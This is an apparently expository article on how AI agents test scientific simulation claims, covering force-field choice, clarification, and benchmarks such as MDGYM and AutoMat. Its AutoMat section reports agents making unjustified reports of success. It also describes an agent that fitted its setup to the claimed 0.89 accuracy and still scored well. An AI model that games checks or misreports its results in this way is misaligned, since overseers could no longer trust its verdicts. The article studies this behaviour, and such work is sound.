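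Telling models to look for problems helped only in some cases. The main tests told each model to act as a requirements analyst, identify critical gaps and check for contradictions. Somasekharan and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with a plainer instruction to ask whatever questions it naturally would. Compared with the plainer instruction, the detailed ones raised its grounded rate on contradictions by 18 points in fluid mechanics and 11 in materials science. For missing information, the plainer instruction did about as well or better in three of the four domains.

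The absolute rates need caution because, after a trial, Somasekharan and colleagues removed cases that all the models solved well, which lowers every score. Some planted gaps may also not be real gaps. One published example counts the choice of which two edges of an L-shaped part are fixed as a silent assumption, but the printed request already identifies them as x = 0 and y = 0.

The grader is a more serious limitation. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the main results, including its own. On 80 conversations, it agreed with a human expert 87.5 per cent of the time about whether the final specification was correct, but only 71.2 per cent of the time about whether the model had reached it by asking. In one of these conversations, the model was asked to apply Bernoulli's equation, which assumes no energy loss, to a hydraulic jump, where flowing water suddenly deepens and loses a lot of energy. The model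 pointed out the conflict at once. The expert gave it credit, but GPT-5.2, an alternative grader, didn't. There was only one expert. All 80 conversations came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the comparison can't show whether Gemini favoured itself over its competitors.

The simulated user is unusually helpful. It has the complete task, answers consistently and has no stake in the result. When Somasekharan and colleagues compared three models in the role of the user, the overall grounded rate on 80 cases varied by less than four points, but all three models followed the same instructions. A real claimant might not know the compressibility of the oil, or might give a value for the wrong pressure. No study has yet been done with people.

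Those five models are also no longer the strongest available, but newer ones still seldom ask for clarification. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, on 48 computer tasks such as setting file permissions and writing reports. Each model ran in four harnesses, the programs that manage its context and tools. When the tasks were incomplete or ambiguous, the average rate of asking was between 8.5 and 10.7 per cent in three harnesses and 26.6 per cent in the fourth.

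The agents' behaviour depended on whether they could finish without the missing information. With a complete description, they finished 77 per cent of the tasks. When Huang and colleagues removed the restrictions on what the agents were allowed to do, they still finished 77.5 per cent, but no run both finished the task and respected the restrictions. That is partly to be expected, since the agents hadn't been told the restrictions. But they could have asked, and Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the questions they did ask would have raised success by only about 3 percentage points, compared with 24 when the goal was missing. These weren't scientific simulations, but a simulation with a default can also run without the missing detail, so nothing prompts a question about it.

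### Two systems built for incomplete requests

Some developers report much better results. *A Self-Correcting Multi-Agent Framework for Language-Based Physics Simulation and Explanation* (Park, Moon and Ryu, 2025) describes MCP-SIM, a system of cooperating agents that turns vague requests into simulations and written explanations. The agents clarify the request, write the code, diagnose errors and revise. Park, Moon and Ryu report that MCP-SIM succeeded on all 12 of their test tasks.

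Twelve tasks are too few to establish a success rate near 100 per cent. If each task were an independent draw from the requests the system will meet in practice, a system that succeeds 78 per cent of the time would get 12 out of 12 about once in 20 attempts. Success also means different things for a vague request and for a claim. *MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that MCP-SIM infers the missing details itself. That can suit a user with a vague request, because any sensible completion will do. But a claimant usually has particular conditions in mind, and a sensible completion may not match them.

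In MarkovSim, the system that Lei, Chen and Zhang built for the engineering program Abaqus, an agent instead compares the request with a checklist of what a complete task must contain and asks the engineer about any gaps before it plans a model. At first it asks only for what it needs to choose an approach, such as geometry, materials and loads. It asks further questions when later steps require them.

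Lei and colleagues illustrate the difference with a request for a model of "a cube under uniaxial compression". Without the checklist, a language model immediately wrote 193 lines of code for a steel cube 10 mm across, squeezed by 0.5 mm, with its base fixed in every direction. With the checklist, the agent asked about the size, material, load and desired output, and whether the base should be free to spread sideways.

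Besides leaving no record, the silent version combines numbers that are each unremarkable but together describe a material that doesn't exist. Squeezing the cube by 0.5 mm is a strain of 5 per cent. The code treats steel as perfectly elastic with a stiffness of 200,000 megapascals, so the stress comes to roughly 10,000 megapascals. Ordinary structural steel begins to deform permanently at about 250 megapascals, but the simulation would still run.

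In tests of MarkovSim on six engineering problems, each run three times, 16 of the 18 results were within 10 per cent of the published answer. This is weak evidence that the system can handle incomplete requests, because the problems were mostly standard benchmarks with fixed reference answers, and Lei and colleagues didn't run the system without its questioning phase for comparison. A more capable language model, Claude Opus 4.8, also stood in for the engineer. It reviewed the work at 134 points and made 27 corrections, all about what the simulation should represent, such as the direction of a load, rather than the software.

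Review by this stand-in didn't catch every error. In one of the two failed runs, the reported stress had the right size but the wrong sign, which would turn compression into tension. Neither the system's own checks nor the reviewer caught the error. A judge relying on that run would have reached the wrong verdict on any claim about whether the material was in compression or tension.

### When nobody can answer

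A judge often has only a published sentence and no way to reach its author, and papers tend to omit settings that a simulation needs. The judge can look for the missing detail in the surrounding text, apply the field's conventions, or return "undetermined".

Filling in missing details from the context is the best-justified option, because the context is part of what the claimant said. If the paragraph before the claim describes a wall inside a building, the simulation shouldn't include a gale. But the judge may take a value that belongs to something else. For example, an article may report the conductivity of three walls and make its claim about only one. The judge can reduce this risk by recording the sentence each value came from, so that a reader can check that the value applies to the claim.

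Conventions are useful when the context doesn't supply a missing detail, because writers leave out what they expect their readers to know. Conventions also make results comparable, since two judges who follow the same one will run the same test.

However, a field may have more than one convention. When JutulGPT explained its simpler oil-and-water example, it described slight compressibility as optional and noted that modellers often include it to make the calculation more robust. Constant densities are also common, so convention alone can't determine which fluid a claim about a reservoir refers to. A convention may also exist for convenience and have little to do with the system in the claim. Some claims are interesting because they concern unusual conditions, which a conventional value would remove.

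A software default is weaker evidence than either. The software's developers chose it so that many different simulations would run, without knowing about this claim. It should count as a convention only if specialists in the field would choose the same value themselves.

A judge that returns "undetermined" when a claim leaves out a detail avoids attributing to claimants something they never said, and gives them a reason to state their conditions next time. But every claim leaves something out, so a judge that stopped at every gap would never reach a verdict. Vague claims would then be impossible to refute, which would reward careless writing.

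The judge can avoid much of this difficulty by checking whether the missing detail could change the verdict, the same test used earlier for missing context. The heated wall passes 60 °C whenever h is below 30 W/m²K. If the context places the wall indoors, where h rarely exceeds about 10, the judge can report "supported" without knowing the exact value. If the wall could be outdoors in a strong wind, the claim as written is undetermined, but the judge can report that it holds for h below 30 and fails above that.

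If the judge assumes a value, it should record that value before running the simulation. A judge that first gets 54 °C with h = 40 and then decides that the claimant must have meant still air has chosen its assumption to fit a verdict. The final log would contain a value and a plausible reason either way, so a reader could detect this only if the log also showed when the judge made the choice and which runs came before it.

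## Force fields and other models that decide the verdict

In a molecular simulation, the judge's largest assumption can be the force field, which is named in a single line of the input file. The judge can log every value it assumes and still leave this choice out of the log. Changing the force field can reverse the verdict even when the rest of the specification stays the same.

### What a force field contains

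A molecular simulation moves each atom according to the force on it, which depends on how the total energy changes when the atom moves. The true energy depends on the electrons and takes far too long to calculate for a large system, so a force field approximates it with a sum of simple terms. *MDGYM* (Kumar, Rajput and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of AI agents on molecular simulations, gives the standard terms for molecules.

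| Term | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Bond stretching | k_b(r − r₀)² | a spring with natural length r₀ between two bonded atoms |
| Angle bending | k_θ(θ − θ₀)² | a spring that holds the angle between two bonds near θ₀ |
| Twisting | (Vₙ/2)[1 + cos(nφ − δ)] | an energy that rises and falls n times as a chain of four atoms twists through a full turn |
| Attraction and repulsion | 4ε[(σ/r)¹² − (σ/r)⁶] | the Lennard-Jones formula |
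| Electric charge | q₁q₂/(4πε₀r) | the force between the fixed charges on two atoms (ε₀ is a constant of nature, unrelated to ε) |

The program sums the first three terms over all bonds, angles and four-atom chains, and the last two over pairs of atoms. Metals need other formulas, such as the embedded-atom potential, in which an atom's energy depends on how closely its neighbours surround it.

The formula limits which claims a simulation can test. The spring in the first row can stretch but never break, so no simulation with these terms can show a molecule burning at any temperature. A judge that used these terms to test the claim "this plastic can catch fire" would wrongly report "refuted". Testing claims about reactions requires a force field such as ReaxFF, in which bonds can form and break.

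Developers fit the constants to measurements, such as a liquid's density and the heat needed to evaporate it, or to quantum calculations on small molecules. The fitted constants partly make up for what the formula omits. In liquid water, for example, each molecule's neighbours shift its electrons and make it more polar than it would be alone. TIP3P, a common water model, can't represent this shift because its charges are fixed, so its developers made them permanently larger. A TIP3P molecule has a polarity of 2.35 debye, compared with 1.85 for a real molecule on its own. This works reasonably well for the liquid near room temperature, but it makes molecules in steam attract each other too strongly. For this reason, scientists trust a force field only for the substances, conditions and properties it was fitted to or tested on.

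### Why the engine accepts an unsuitable force field

A simulation engine such as LAMMPS or GROMACS can report that a constant is missing or that a line has too many values. But the file of constants is a list of numbers, so the engine has no record of the temperatures or substances for which they are valid. Kumar and colleagues explain that the engine will integrate forces from an unsuitable force field without reporting an error.

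*Automating MD simulations for Proteins using Large language Models* (Barati Farimani, Chandrasekhar and Barati Farimani, 2025) describes a program that assigned constants to iperoxo, a drug-like molecule, by analogy with known molecules. The program copied the constants for iperoxo's carbon-carbon triple bond onto the single bonds on either side, which set their natural length to 1.22 ångströms instead of about 1.50. The engine reported no error because no constant was missing.

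The same molecule had seven twisting terms that should have been zero, and these did crash two preparatory runs. The system, NAMD-Agent, has a detector for suspicious constants, which corrected both faults before the main simulation. The detector works because chemists know how long a single carbon bond is, but most charges and values of ε have no similar rule.

### Does water freeze near 0 °C?

Suppose a judge has to test the claim "water freezes near 0 °C at atmospheric pressure". It fills one half of a box with ice and the other half with liquid water, holds the temperature and pressure constant, and watches which half grows. The claim counts as "supported" if the ice grows at −10 °C and melts at +10 °C.

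Carlos Vega, Eduardo Sanz and José Abascal published the melting point of ordinary ice under six common water models in *The Journal of Chemical Physics* in 2005. They started from a model whose melting point they already knew, gradually adjusted its constants to match those of another model, and calculated how the melting point changed. Abascal, Vega and co-workers published two more models that year, TIP4P/2005 and TIP4P/Ice. The table gives the melting points they reported for six of the eight models and the verdict each model would produce.

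| Water model | Melting point of ordinary ice | Ice at −10 °C | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIP3P | 146 K (−127 °C) | melts | refuted |
| SPC/E | 215 K (−58 °C) | melts | refuted |
| TIP4P | 232 K (−41 °C) | melts | refuted |
| TIP4P/2005 | 252 K (−21 °C) | melts | refuted |
| TIP4P/Ice | 272 K (−1 °C) | grows | supported |
| TIP5P | 274 K (+1 °C) | grows | supported |

At +10 °C the ice melts in all six. The box, the temperature control and the analysis are the same in every row, and a longer run or a smaller time step would not make the verdicts agree. In 2006, Ramón García Fernández, Abascal and Vega used a different method, simulating ice in contact with liquid water, and found melting points that agreed with the earlier ones within statistical error.

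Small changes in the constants can cause these differences. TIP4P and TIP4P/Ice use the same formula and almost the same shape of molecule, but each hydrogen atom has a charge of 0.52 proton charges in TIP4P and 0.59 in TIP4P/Ice. The electrical force depends on the product of two charges, so increasing every charge by 13 per cent strengthens the force by about 29 per cent. TIP4P/Ice also has a larger ε, and its ice melts at a temperature 40 degrees higher.

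The verdict "refuted" in the first row is correct for TIP3P water, but the claim was about real water. A judge could easily choose TIP3P, because protein simulations conventionally use it. TIP3P is adequate for many claims about proteins in warm water, but it is the worst of the six models for a claim about freezing.

### The same problem in quantum calculations

Density functional theory calculates the energy of a solid from the density of its electrons. One part of that energy, exchange and correlation, has no usable exact formula, so scientists choose an approximation called a functional. Two popular functionals are PBE and HSE06, the second of which takes much more computing time.

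The choice affects the calculated band gap of a semiconductor, which is the energy an electron needs to break free and carry current. A crystal absorbs light strongly only if each particle of light has at least this much energy. Suppose the claim is "pure silicon is transparent to infrared light with a wavelength of 1,550 nanometres". Each particle of this light carries 0.80 electronvolts. Published calculations typically give silicon a band gap of about 0.6 electronvolts with PBE and about 1.2 with HSE06. A judge using PBE would conclude that silicon absorbs the light and refute the claim, while a judge using HSE06 would support it. The measured gap is about 1.1 electronvolts, and engineers send light of this wavelength through silicon chips.

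Converging a calculation does not prevent this. In *TritonDFT*, Hu, Talit and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that runs such calculations, and they test how well language models set the numerical parameters for 68 crystals. Their strictest target is an error below 0.001 electronvolts per atom, measured against their own converged calculations rather than experiments. An agent using PBE could meet this target for silicon and still get the band gap wrong by half an electronvolt.

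### What makes a model fit for a claim

A model can be fit for one claim and unfit for another about the same substance. *The curious case of A31P, a topology-switching mutant* (2024) simulates a mutant protein with a force field from the Amber family that is known to make unfolded proteins too compact. The paper calls this fault "mostly irrelevant" because its simulations start from folded proteins. That is reasonable as long as the protein stays folded, but if it began to unfold, the fault would affect the rest of the simulation. The simulations also use the TIP3P water model at 320 kelvin, which is 174 degrees above the model's melting point, so its error in simulating freezing doesn't matter here.

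The judge therefore has to check that the model covers the substance and conditions in the claim, and that someone has measured its accuracy for the observable, rather than rely on its general reputation. *Current MD forcefields fail to capture key features of protein structure* (2020) compares simulations of cyclophilin A, a protein with a well-known folded structure. Under two Amber force fields, the simulated protein settled into a steady shape after about 100 nanoseconds. Under a third force field, CHARMM36m, it kept drifting in a way that suggested partial unfolding in longer runs. A judge testing "cyclophilin A stays folded" could reach either verdict, depending on which of these commonly used protein force fields it chose.

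*PolyJarvis* (Zhao, Chandrasekhar and Barati Farimani, 2026) describes an agent that simulates polymers, the long-chain molecules in plastics. It reports that for polyethylene glycol (PEG), a force field called PCFF gives a density of about 1.06 g/cm³, 5.2 per cent below the experimental range of 1.118 to 1.121 g/cm³. Another force field, COMPASS, comes within 0.7 per cent of the range, so it gives at least 1.11 g/cm³. A judge testing "PEG without crystals is denser than 1.1 g/cm³" would therefore refute the claim with PCFF and support it with COMPASS. The experimental range is itself partly an estimate, extrapolated from measurements on the melt, because nobody has directly measured PEG without crystals at 300 kelvin.

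The model's error also has to be smaller than the effect in the claim. PCFF underestimated the density of all six polymers for which Zhao and colleagues used it, by 1.4 to 5.2 per cent. Suppose a claim says that one polymer is 3 per cent denser than another. If the force field underestimated both densities by 4 per cent, the errors would cancel and the comparison would still be correct. But the errors differ by up to 3.8 percentage points between polymers, which is more than the claimed difference. The judge should answer "undetermined" unless it has evidence that the errors for these two polymers are similar.

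### When the answer was already in the model

TIP4P/Ice passes the freezing test with a result of −1 °C, but the test is circular because the model's developers fitted its constants partly to the measured melting behaviour of ice. The result shows that the fit succeeded, but it adds almost no evidence that water freezes near 0 °C. The verdict "supported" is true, but the judge could have reached it by looking up the freezing point.

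The fit makes the model more useful for other claims. A judge testing how fast ice grows at −10 °C needs a model in which ice grows at that temperature at all. The developers did not fit the model to the growth rate, so the result is informative.

TIP5P is more independent because its developers fitted it to liquid water, particularly to the temperature at which the liquid is densest. Its melting point of +1 °C is therefore a real prediction. But Vega, Sanz and Abascal found that at this melting point, the model makes a dense form called ice II more stable than ordinary ice, although real ice II needs a pressure of roughly 2,000 atmospheres or more. TIP5P's accurate melting point may therefore be partly luck.

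A judge can also make a test circular by how it selects a model. If it tries six water models and keeps the one that freezes at 0 °C, it has fitted the model to the claim even though it changed no constants.

In *MDForge*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) show that a simulation design can fit the data used to tune it and still predict new cases poorly. MDForge is an agent that designs simulations of how strongly small "guest" molecules bind inside larger "host" molecules. For each host, it revises its design using feedback based on the measured binding strengths of four guests. Wang and colleagues then test the design on guests not used in the feedback. For a host called OAH, the best design ranked the four training guests correctly by binding strength. Of the ten pairs among the five new guests, it ordered only six correctly, which is barely better than chance.

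A measurement of the substance in the claim would make the simulation unnecessary, so the judge has to rely on the model's accuracy for similar substances. Zhao and colleagues' results for seven known polymers indicate how far to trust the predicted density of an eighth, but only if the eighth is similar enough, which is again a judgement about coverage.

### How agents choose

Most agents that run molecular simulations have some procedure for choosing a force field, but few studies test the choice itself. *An Agentic Orchestration of Atomistic Simulations* (Somasundaram, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a LAMMPS agent, developed at Los Alamos National Laboratory, that chooses a force field by comparing many candidates.

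| Study | What determines the force field | What the results were compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | a rule for each class of polymer, which a language model can propose to override | measured properties |
| Somasundaram and colleagues | a language model's choice from a public repository | another program using the same force field |
| Wang and colleagues | a language model's design, reviewed by three critics | measured binding strengths |
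| Barati Farimani and colleagues | the tools and the user's prompt | mostly published simulations and known structures |
| Kumar and colleagues | the task description | the researchers' own simulations |

PolyJarvis assigns each polymer to one of 21 classes by its backbone, and the class determines the initial force field. If the polymer contains a chemical group known to cause trouble, a program first tries to build the simulation with that force field. This shows only that the constants exist. A language model then compares the plan with published simulations of the same polymer and may propose changes, which a separate step accepts or rejects.

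The comparison with experiments came afterwards. Thirteen of 19 results met the limits that Zhao and colleagues had set, which were 5 per cent for density, 30 per cent for stiffness under pressure, and 50 degrees for the glass transition, the temperature at which a polymer changes from rubbery to glassy. For PEG, the procedure had selected PCFF, which failed on both density and stiffness. COMPASS would have been a better choice because it met both limits. The published figures for stiffness don't quite agree. PCFF was 36.2 per cent too stiff, and a reduction of 21.8 per cent would leave COMPASS about 6.5 per cent too stiff, not the 14 per cent reported, though both values are within the limit.

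The force field may not cause every failure. The predicted glass transition temperature of polylactic acid was 112 degrees too high, but changing the cooling rate and the size of the temperature steps shifted it by up to 101 degrees. Simulations cool a polymer many orders of magnitude faster than a laboratory does, so part of the error probably comes from the cooling. A judge that replaced the force field to correct the whole error could introduce a second error that happens to cancel the one from cooling.

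The LAMMPS agent chooses a force field, also called a potential, from a repository of published potentials kept by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Somasundaram and colleagues asked it for copper's cold curve, which describes how the energy of a crystal at absolute zero changes as the crystal is squeezed or stretched. A language model wrote a short assessment of each of the repository's 101 copper potentials, based on their descriptions. Another model read all the assessments and chose a potential that Mishin and co-workers published in 2001. An earlier agent, given the same request, chose one from 1986.

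The procedure usefully records why the agent preferred one potential to another, so a person can read its reasons 100. But the choice has better support than those reasons give it. The agent mentioned that the potential describes copper well at its normal spacing and comes in a convenient format for LAMMPS. A cold curve also covers compressed copper, and the best argument for the 2001 potential is that its developers tested it on deformed crystals. Somasundaram and colleagues make that argument in their commentary, but it is missing from the agent's printed reasons. The agent's first reason also risks being circular, because developers usually fit such potentials to the crystal's normal spacing, energy and stiffness, which largely determine the cold curve near its lowest point. Only parts of the curve farther from that point would test a claim independently.

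Somasundaram and colleagues didn't compare the copper result with measurements. They tested the agent's accuracy on aluminium, against a toolkit called LAVA that used the same potential. Both found a lattice constant of 4.032 ångströms instead of the real 4.05. The comparison couldn't reveal this error because it came from the potential they shared, but it did reveal an error in the agent's method. With a short prompt, the agent found a melting point of 868 kelvin, while LAVA found 934. When the prompt described the method of simulating solid and liquid side by side, the agent's result rose to between 947 and 950 kelvin, within LAVA's margin of error.

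In MDForge, a language model writes the complete simulation as code, including the force field. Three other instances of a language model act as specialists in force fields, sampling and analysis. They discuss the design before and after each run, and each specialist's advice counts for more if its earlier predictions were right. With a host called CB[7], the selected design ordered 35 of the 45 pairs of new guests correctly, compared with 28 for the best simpler method and 30 for MDForge without the discussion. Wang and colleagues removed all three specialists at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much the force-field specialist contributed.

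The guests are scored by their order because force fields tend to shift all the binding strengths in one direction. Ranking removes the shift only if it is the same for every guest. For example, a force field that exaggerates the binding of positively charged guests to CB[7] would rank them too high in a list that also contained neutral guests. A good ranking also can't settle a claim about a threshold, such as "this molecule binds more strongly than 10 kilocalories per mole".

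MDForge identified a new guest for CB[7], and nuclear magnetic resonance measurements confirmed that the molecule binds extremely strongly. This single success is better evidence than agreement with another simulation, but it can't show how often such predictions fail.

Barati Farimani and colleagues conclude that NAMD-Agent "clearly identified the case in which the choice of force field affected the outcome", but their reported results don't compare any system under two force fields. The proteins all use the CHARMM family, which most of the prompts request by name. The nearest case is iperoxo, where the detector corrected faulty constants within one force field.

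The main test concerns p53, a protein that binds to DNA and helps prevent cancer. The simulations found fewer hydrogen bonds between the protein and the DNA in two cancer-related mutants than in the normal protein. The three proteins ranked in the same order as in an earlier published simulation. Both studies used the CHARMM36 force field and the same starting structure. Their agreement shows that the agent carried out the procedure properly, but a fault in CHARMM36 would affect both studies in the same way.

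In a harder test, the agent calculated binding energies for 16 related molecules that block the enzyme TYK2. The correlation with measured values was only 0.31, where 1 would be perfect. After the first five molecules it had been 0.81, so a judge that stopped there would have trusted the method far too much. Barati Farimani and colleagues blame their simplified way of calculating binding energy. They cite an earlier study that reached 0.93 with a more rigorous method, but that study also used a different force field, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

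### What MDGYM measures

Kumar and colleagues built MDGYM from 169 simulation problems for LAMMPS and GROMACS, covering metals, polymers, proteins and other materials. Each problem specifies the force field and includes the necessary files. The agent writes and runs the simulation within a time limit, then reports one or more quantities. An answer counts as correct if it is within 5 per cent of the value from the researchers' own simulation.

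| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21% | 7% | 4% |
| Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex | 21% | 4% | 4% |
| OpenHands with Qwen3-Coder | 2% | near 0% | near 0% |
| OpenHands with gpt-oss-20B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Five human experts worked on ten problems each and got 87 of 95 quantities right. That isn't directly comparable with the table, which counts a problem as correct only if every quantity is right, but the gap is large. The tests took place in April and May 2026, and newer models may do better. In Barati Farimani and colleagues' study, the newer Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol completed the whole p53 procedure, although they had 45 ready-made tools and only one kind of system to simulate.

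The agents often failed to produce any answer. That is inconvenient for a judge, but wrong answers are worse because they can mislead it, and they were more common on the hard problems. On the easy problems, Claude Code reported an answer 33 per cent of the time and was right 21 per cent of the time, so about a third of its answers were wrong. On the hard ones, it reported an answer 25 per cent of the time and was right 4 per cent of the time, so about five in six were wrong.

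Kumar and colleagues collected LAMMPS errors from the engine's messages in failed attempts, and 17.6 per cent were errors in specifying the force field. The count covers only faults that the engine could detect, such as missing constants. It leaves out force fields that are complete but unsuitable, because these produce no error message.

MDGYM therefore measures whether an agent can carry out a specified simulation, not whether it would choose the right force field. The force field hardly affects many quantities. Average temperature, for example, appears in 87 of the 169 problems, and in most simulations the temperature control sets it directly. Where the force field does matter, an agent that replaced a poor choice with a better one would lose marks, because the reference value comes from the poor one.

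One published sample problem is to calculate the energy of polyethylene with the AIREBO force field and a Lennard-Jones cut-off of "3.0 Angstrom", the distance beyond which the program ignores the attraction between atoms. But in LAMMPS, the AIREBO cut-off is a multiple of σ, which is 3.4 ångströms for carbon, so entering 3.0 gives 10.2 ångströms. The problem's other settings match an example script supplied with LAMMPS, which uses the value 3.0. If the reference simulation did the same, an agent that copied the number without checking the unit would get the expected energy. An agent that set the cut-off to an actual 3.0 ångströms would remove the attraction between neighbouring chains, whose carbon atoms are about 4 ångströms apart, and its answer could fall outside the 5 per cent limit.

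## Whether the test must copy the claimant's own setup

In MDGYM, an agent earns full marks by matching the researchers' own simulation, even if that simulation describes the material badly. A judge faces a similar choice whenever a claim comes from a published simulation. It can try to reproduce the reported result by following the claimant's procedure, or it can test the claim independently using a sound procedure of its own.

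### Passing one test and failing the other

Suppose two engineers each publish a simulation of a heated wall like the earlier one and claim that its outer face stays above 60 °C. One wall is on a windy coast and the other is indoors, but both engineers use the heat transfer coefficient for still air, h = 2 W/m²K.

| | Wall on the coast | Wall indoors |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature the engineer reports | 95 °C | 85 °C |
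| Temperature when the judge copies the setup | 95 °C | 95 °C |
| Reproduction | succeeds | fails |
| The judge's own setup | h = 40, a strong wind | h = 10, about the highest value indoors |
| Temperature in the judge's own setup | 54 °C | 80 °C |
| Independent test of "above 60 °C" | refuted | supported |

The first engineer calculated correctly but left out the wind. The second reported the wrong temperature, perhaps because of a typo, but the claim still holds.

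If the judge copies the first setup, it can write "the published settings give 95 °C, as reported", but not "supported", because the copy doesn't test the wall in a wind. If it copies the second, it can write "the published settings give 95 °C, not 85 °C", but that doesn't refute the claim. Only the independent test allows a verdict on the wall itself, and the judge should state the conditions it tested, as in "in a strong wind the outer face settles at 54 °C, so the claim fails".

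The context includes wind, so the first engineer's setup lies outside A(c), the set of admissible specifications. An exact copy of a claimant's setup can therefore be an unfaithful test of the claim.

### A transistor without contact resistance

*Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale* (Haonan Huang, 2026) describes a real case that resembles the coastal wall. In 2016, Pizzi and co-workers simulated transistors made from single layers of arsenic or antimony atoms. They concluded that these transistors could meet the semiconductor industry's targets with gates (the parts that switch the current) less than 10 nanometres long. Their model set the electrical resistance between the metal contacts and the layer to zero.

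Huang and an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 spent about a week rebuilding the calculation and checking it against the published figures. Most of the human work went into repairing an old program. A new session of the agent then looked for weaknesses in the physics, and a later one calculated how much contact resistance each transistor could have and still meet its target. The limits were 31, 77 and 125 ohm-micrometres for gates of 5, 6 and 7 nanometres. The lowest value Huang cites from experiments on such thin layers is 123, for a different material. The 5-nanometre limit is about a quarter of that, so the 5-nanometre result failed this independent test even though it had been reproduced.

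The agent graded the 7-nanometre transistor "robust" and the 6-nanometre one "marginal", based partly on a second calculation about impurities. Those grades are generous on contact resistance alone, because the 6-nanometre transistor also fails and the 7-nanometre one passes by only 2 ohm-micrometres if its contacts equal the record.

The agent also replaced the functional with HSE06, which raised the band gap by 69 per cent but lowered the transistor's "on" current by only 4 per cent. In another addition, it mistakenly extended a straight-line fit of three vibration frequencies to a negative value, which normally indicates an unstable crystal. The frequencies should follow a curve there, and a reviewer caught the error by reading the text.

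### AutoMat

*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces AutoMat, a benchmark of how well AI agents reproduce published results. It contains 85 claims from 10 papers. Experts wrote 96 candidate claims with help from the papers' authors and dropped 11 after review. The claims cover quantum calculations, molecular simulations, defects in metals and machine learning. The selection is uneven, since at least 31 claims come from a single paper.

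The agent receives the claim, the paper, a file of background information and, for some claims, the authors' code or data, but not the experts' step-by-step procedure. It can use up to 96 processor cores for 72 hours. It has to plan the work, run it and report whether the evidence supports the claim. Depending on the claim, it must match a single number, find a value within a range, confirm an order or trend, identify a structure or mechanism, or reproduce a figure.

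A language model with access to the hidden procedure then scores the run from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counts as success. The claims fall into three types, depending on what the agent has available.

| Type | What the agent has | Success rate across agents |
|---|---|---|
| From the paper | the paper and standard tools, sometimes with templates | near zero, except for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| From released files | code, trained models or data that the work depends on | 37–71% |
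| Interpretation | the finished output of a simulation | 36–45% |

Huang and colleagues tested five combinations of model and software. Claude Code ran with Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, and OpenAI's Codex ran with GPT-5.4. The fifth was a purpose-built agent that used Sonnet 4.6 and had to plan before changing any files. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 53 per cent of all claims, and GPT-5.4 did worst, with 23 per cent. The purpose-built agent did no better overall than Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6.

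The gap between claims with released files and claims with only a paper is large, but the files may not account for all of it. The two groups contain different claims, and those without files may also be harder. A fairer comparison would give agents the same claims with and without the files.

The next table shows the main kinds of failure as a percentage of each agent's 85 runs. A run can have several.

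| Agent | Incomplete procedure | Deviation from the method | Failed execution | Unjustified report of success | Circular reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 47 | 19 | 14 | 9 | 7 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 52 | 31 | 29 | 20 | 9 |
| Purpose-built, Sonnet 4.6 | 59 | 29 | 40 | 11 | 5 |
| Claude Code, Kimi K2.5 | 41 | 32 | 26 | 21 | 22 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 66 | 20 | 16 | 7 | 6 |

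Incomplete procedures were the most common failure for every agent. In one run, the claim was about an extra bromine atom moving through a crystal, but the supplied files described a missing atom. The agent noticed the difference, then gave up after less than nine minutes without building the structure itself. Another agent assumed that all three files it needed were version 1.4. Two were version 1, so it searched for files that didn't exist and declared the task impossible.

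These labels are only a rough guide, because the evaluator and the experts often chose different ones. They agreed better on the overall scores. On 40 runs, the weighted kappa was 0.69, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance, 1 is perfect, and large disagreements count more than small ones. For claims that agents had to reproduce from the paper, it was 0.59. The evaluator tended to be stricter, and gave five runs a 1 where the experts gave a 3. These disagreements barely affect the success rates, because the evaluator and the experts agreed on whether a run had earned at least a 4 in 38 of the 40 cases.

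Only one expert scored each run, and that expert was an author of the study behind the claim. Authors know their own method best, but they may be less willing than an outsider to accept a different one.

### Whether scoring by fidelity penalises sound tests

AutoMat's instructions to the evaluator reserve the top score for runs that used the "exact methodology" with every parameter matching. A run with an approximately correct method and some different parameters gets a 3, which counts as a failure. The instructions list switching between two common kinds of pseudopotential, the simplified description of an atom's inner electrons, as one example of a deviation. A judge that confirmed a claim with the other kind would therefore lose marks, even though it would have better evidence than a copy provides, because its result wouldn't depend on the original choice of pseudopotential.

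So the scoring penalises some sound independent tests. Huang and colleagues don't report how many of the deviations were reasonable alternatives, so we don't know how large the effect is. Their other examples include plain mistakes, such as training a model on the data reserved for testing it. AutoMat is meant to measure reproduction, so it is right to score fidelity. This is a problem only if someone reads the 53 per cent as the rate at which an agent can judge claims correctly. AutoMat can't measure that, because experts considered every claim in it reproducible, so an agent is never supposed to answer "refuted".

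A bad test can also score well. One claim was that a model predicts the phases of certain alloys with about 0.89 accuracy within a particular temperature range. The agent didn't know which of 35 data columns held the temperature, so it tried several ranges on a plausible-looking column and kept the range whose accuracy came closest to 0.89. The column was wrong, but the accuracy was 0.8894, and the evaluator gave the run a 4. Because the agent used the claimed result to choose its setup, the run was neither a reproduction nor an independent test.

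Withholding the answer prevents this. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave agents the methods and data of 48 social-science papers, but not the results or the original code. The agents still recovered most of the published results. Some failures came from the agents and others from gaps in the papers. A judge has to see the claim, but it could pass the setup to a second model that is told only to find the accuracy in that temperature range.

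*CompMat-Bench* (Zhang, Felix and colleagues, 2026) marks more tolerantly. Its 94 tasks come from 15 materials studies, and fixed rules check only the settings that matter for the physical claim. The rules set a minimum instead of an exact value where a finer calculation would be just as good, and they accept a crystal structure that differs from the reference only by a shift in position. However, a calculated quantity usually has to fall within 10 per cent of the researchers' own result, so a sound method that gives a different answer still fails.

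### Results with later models

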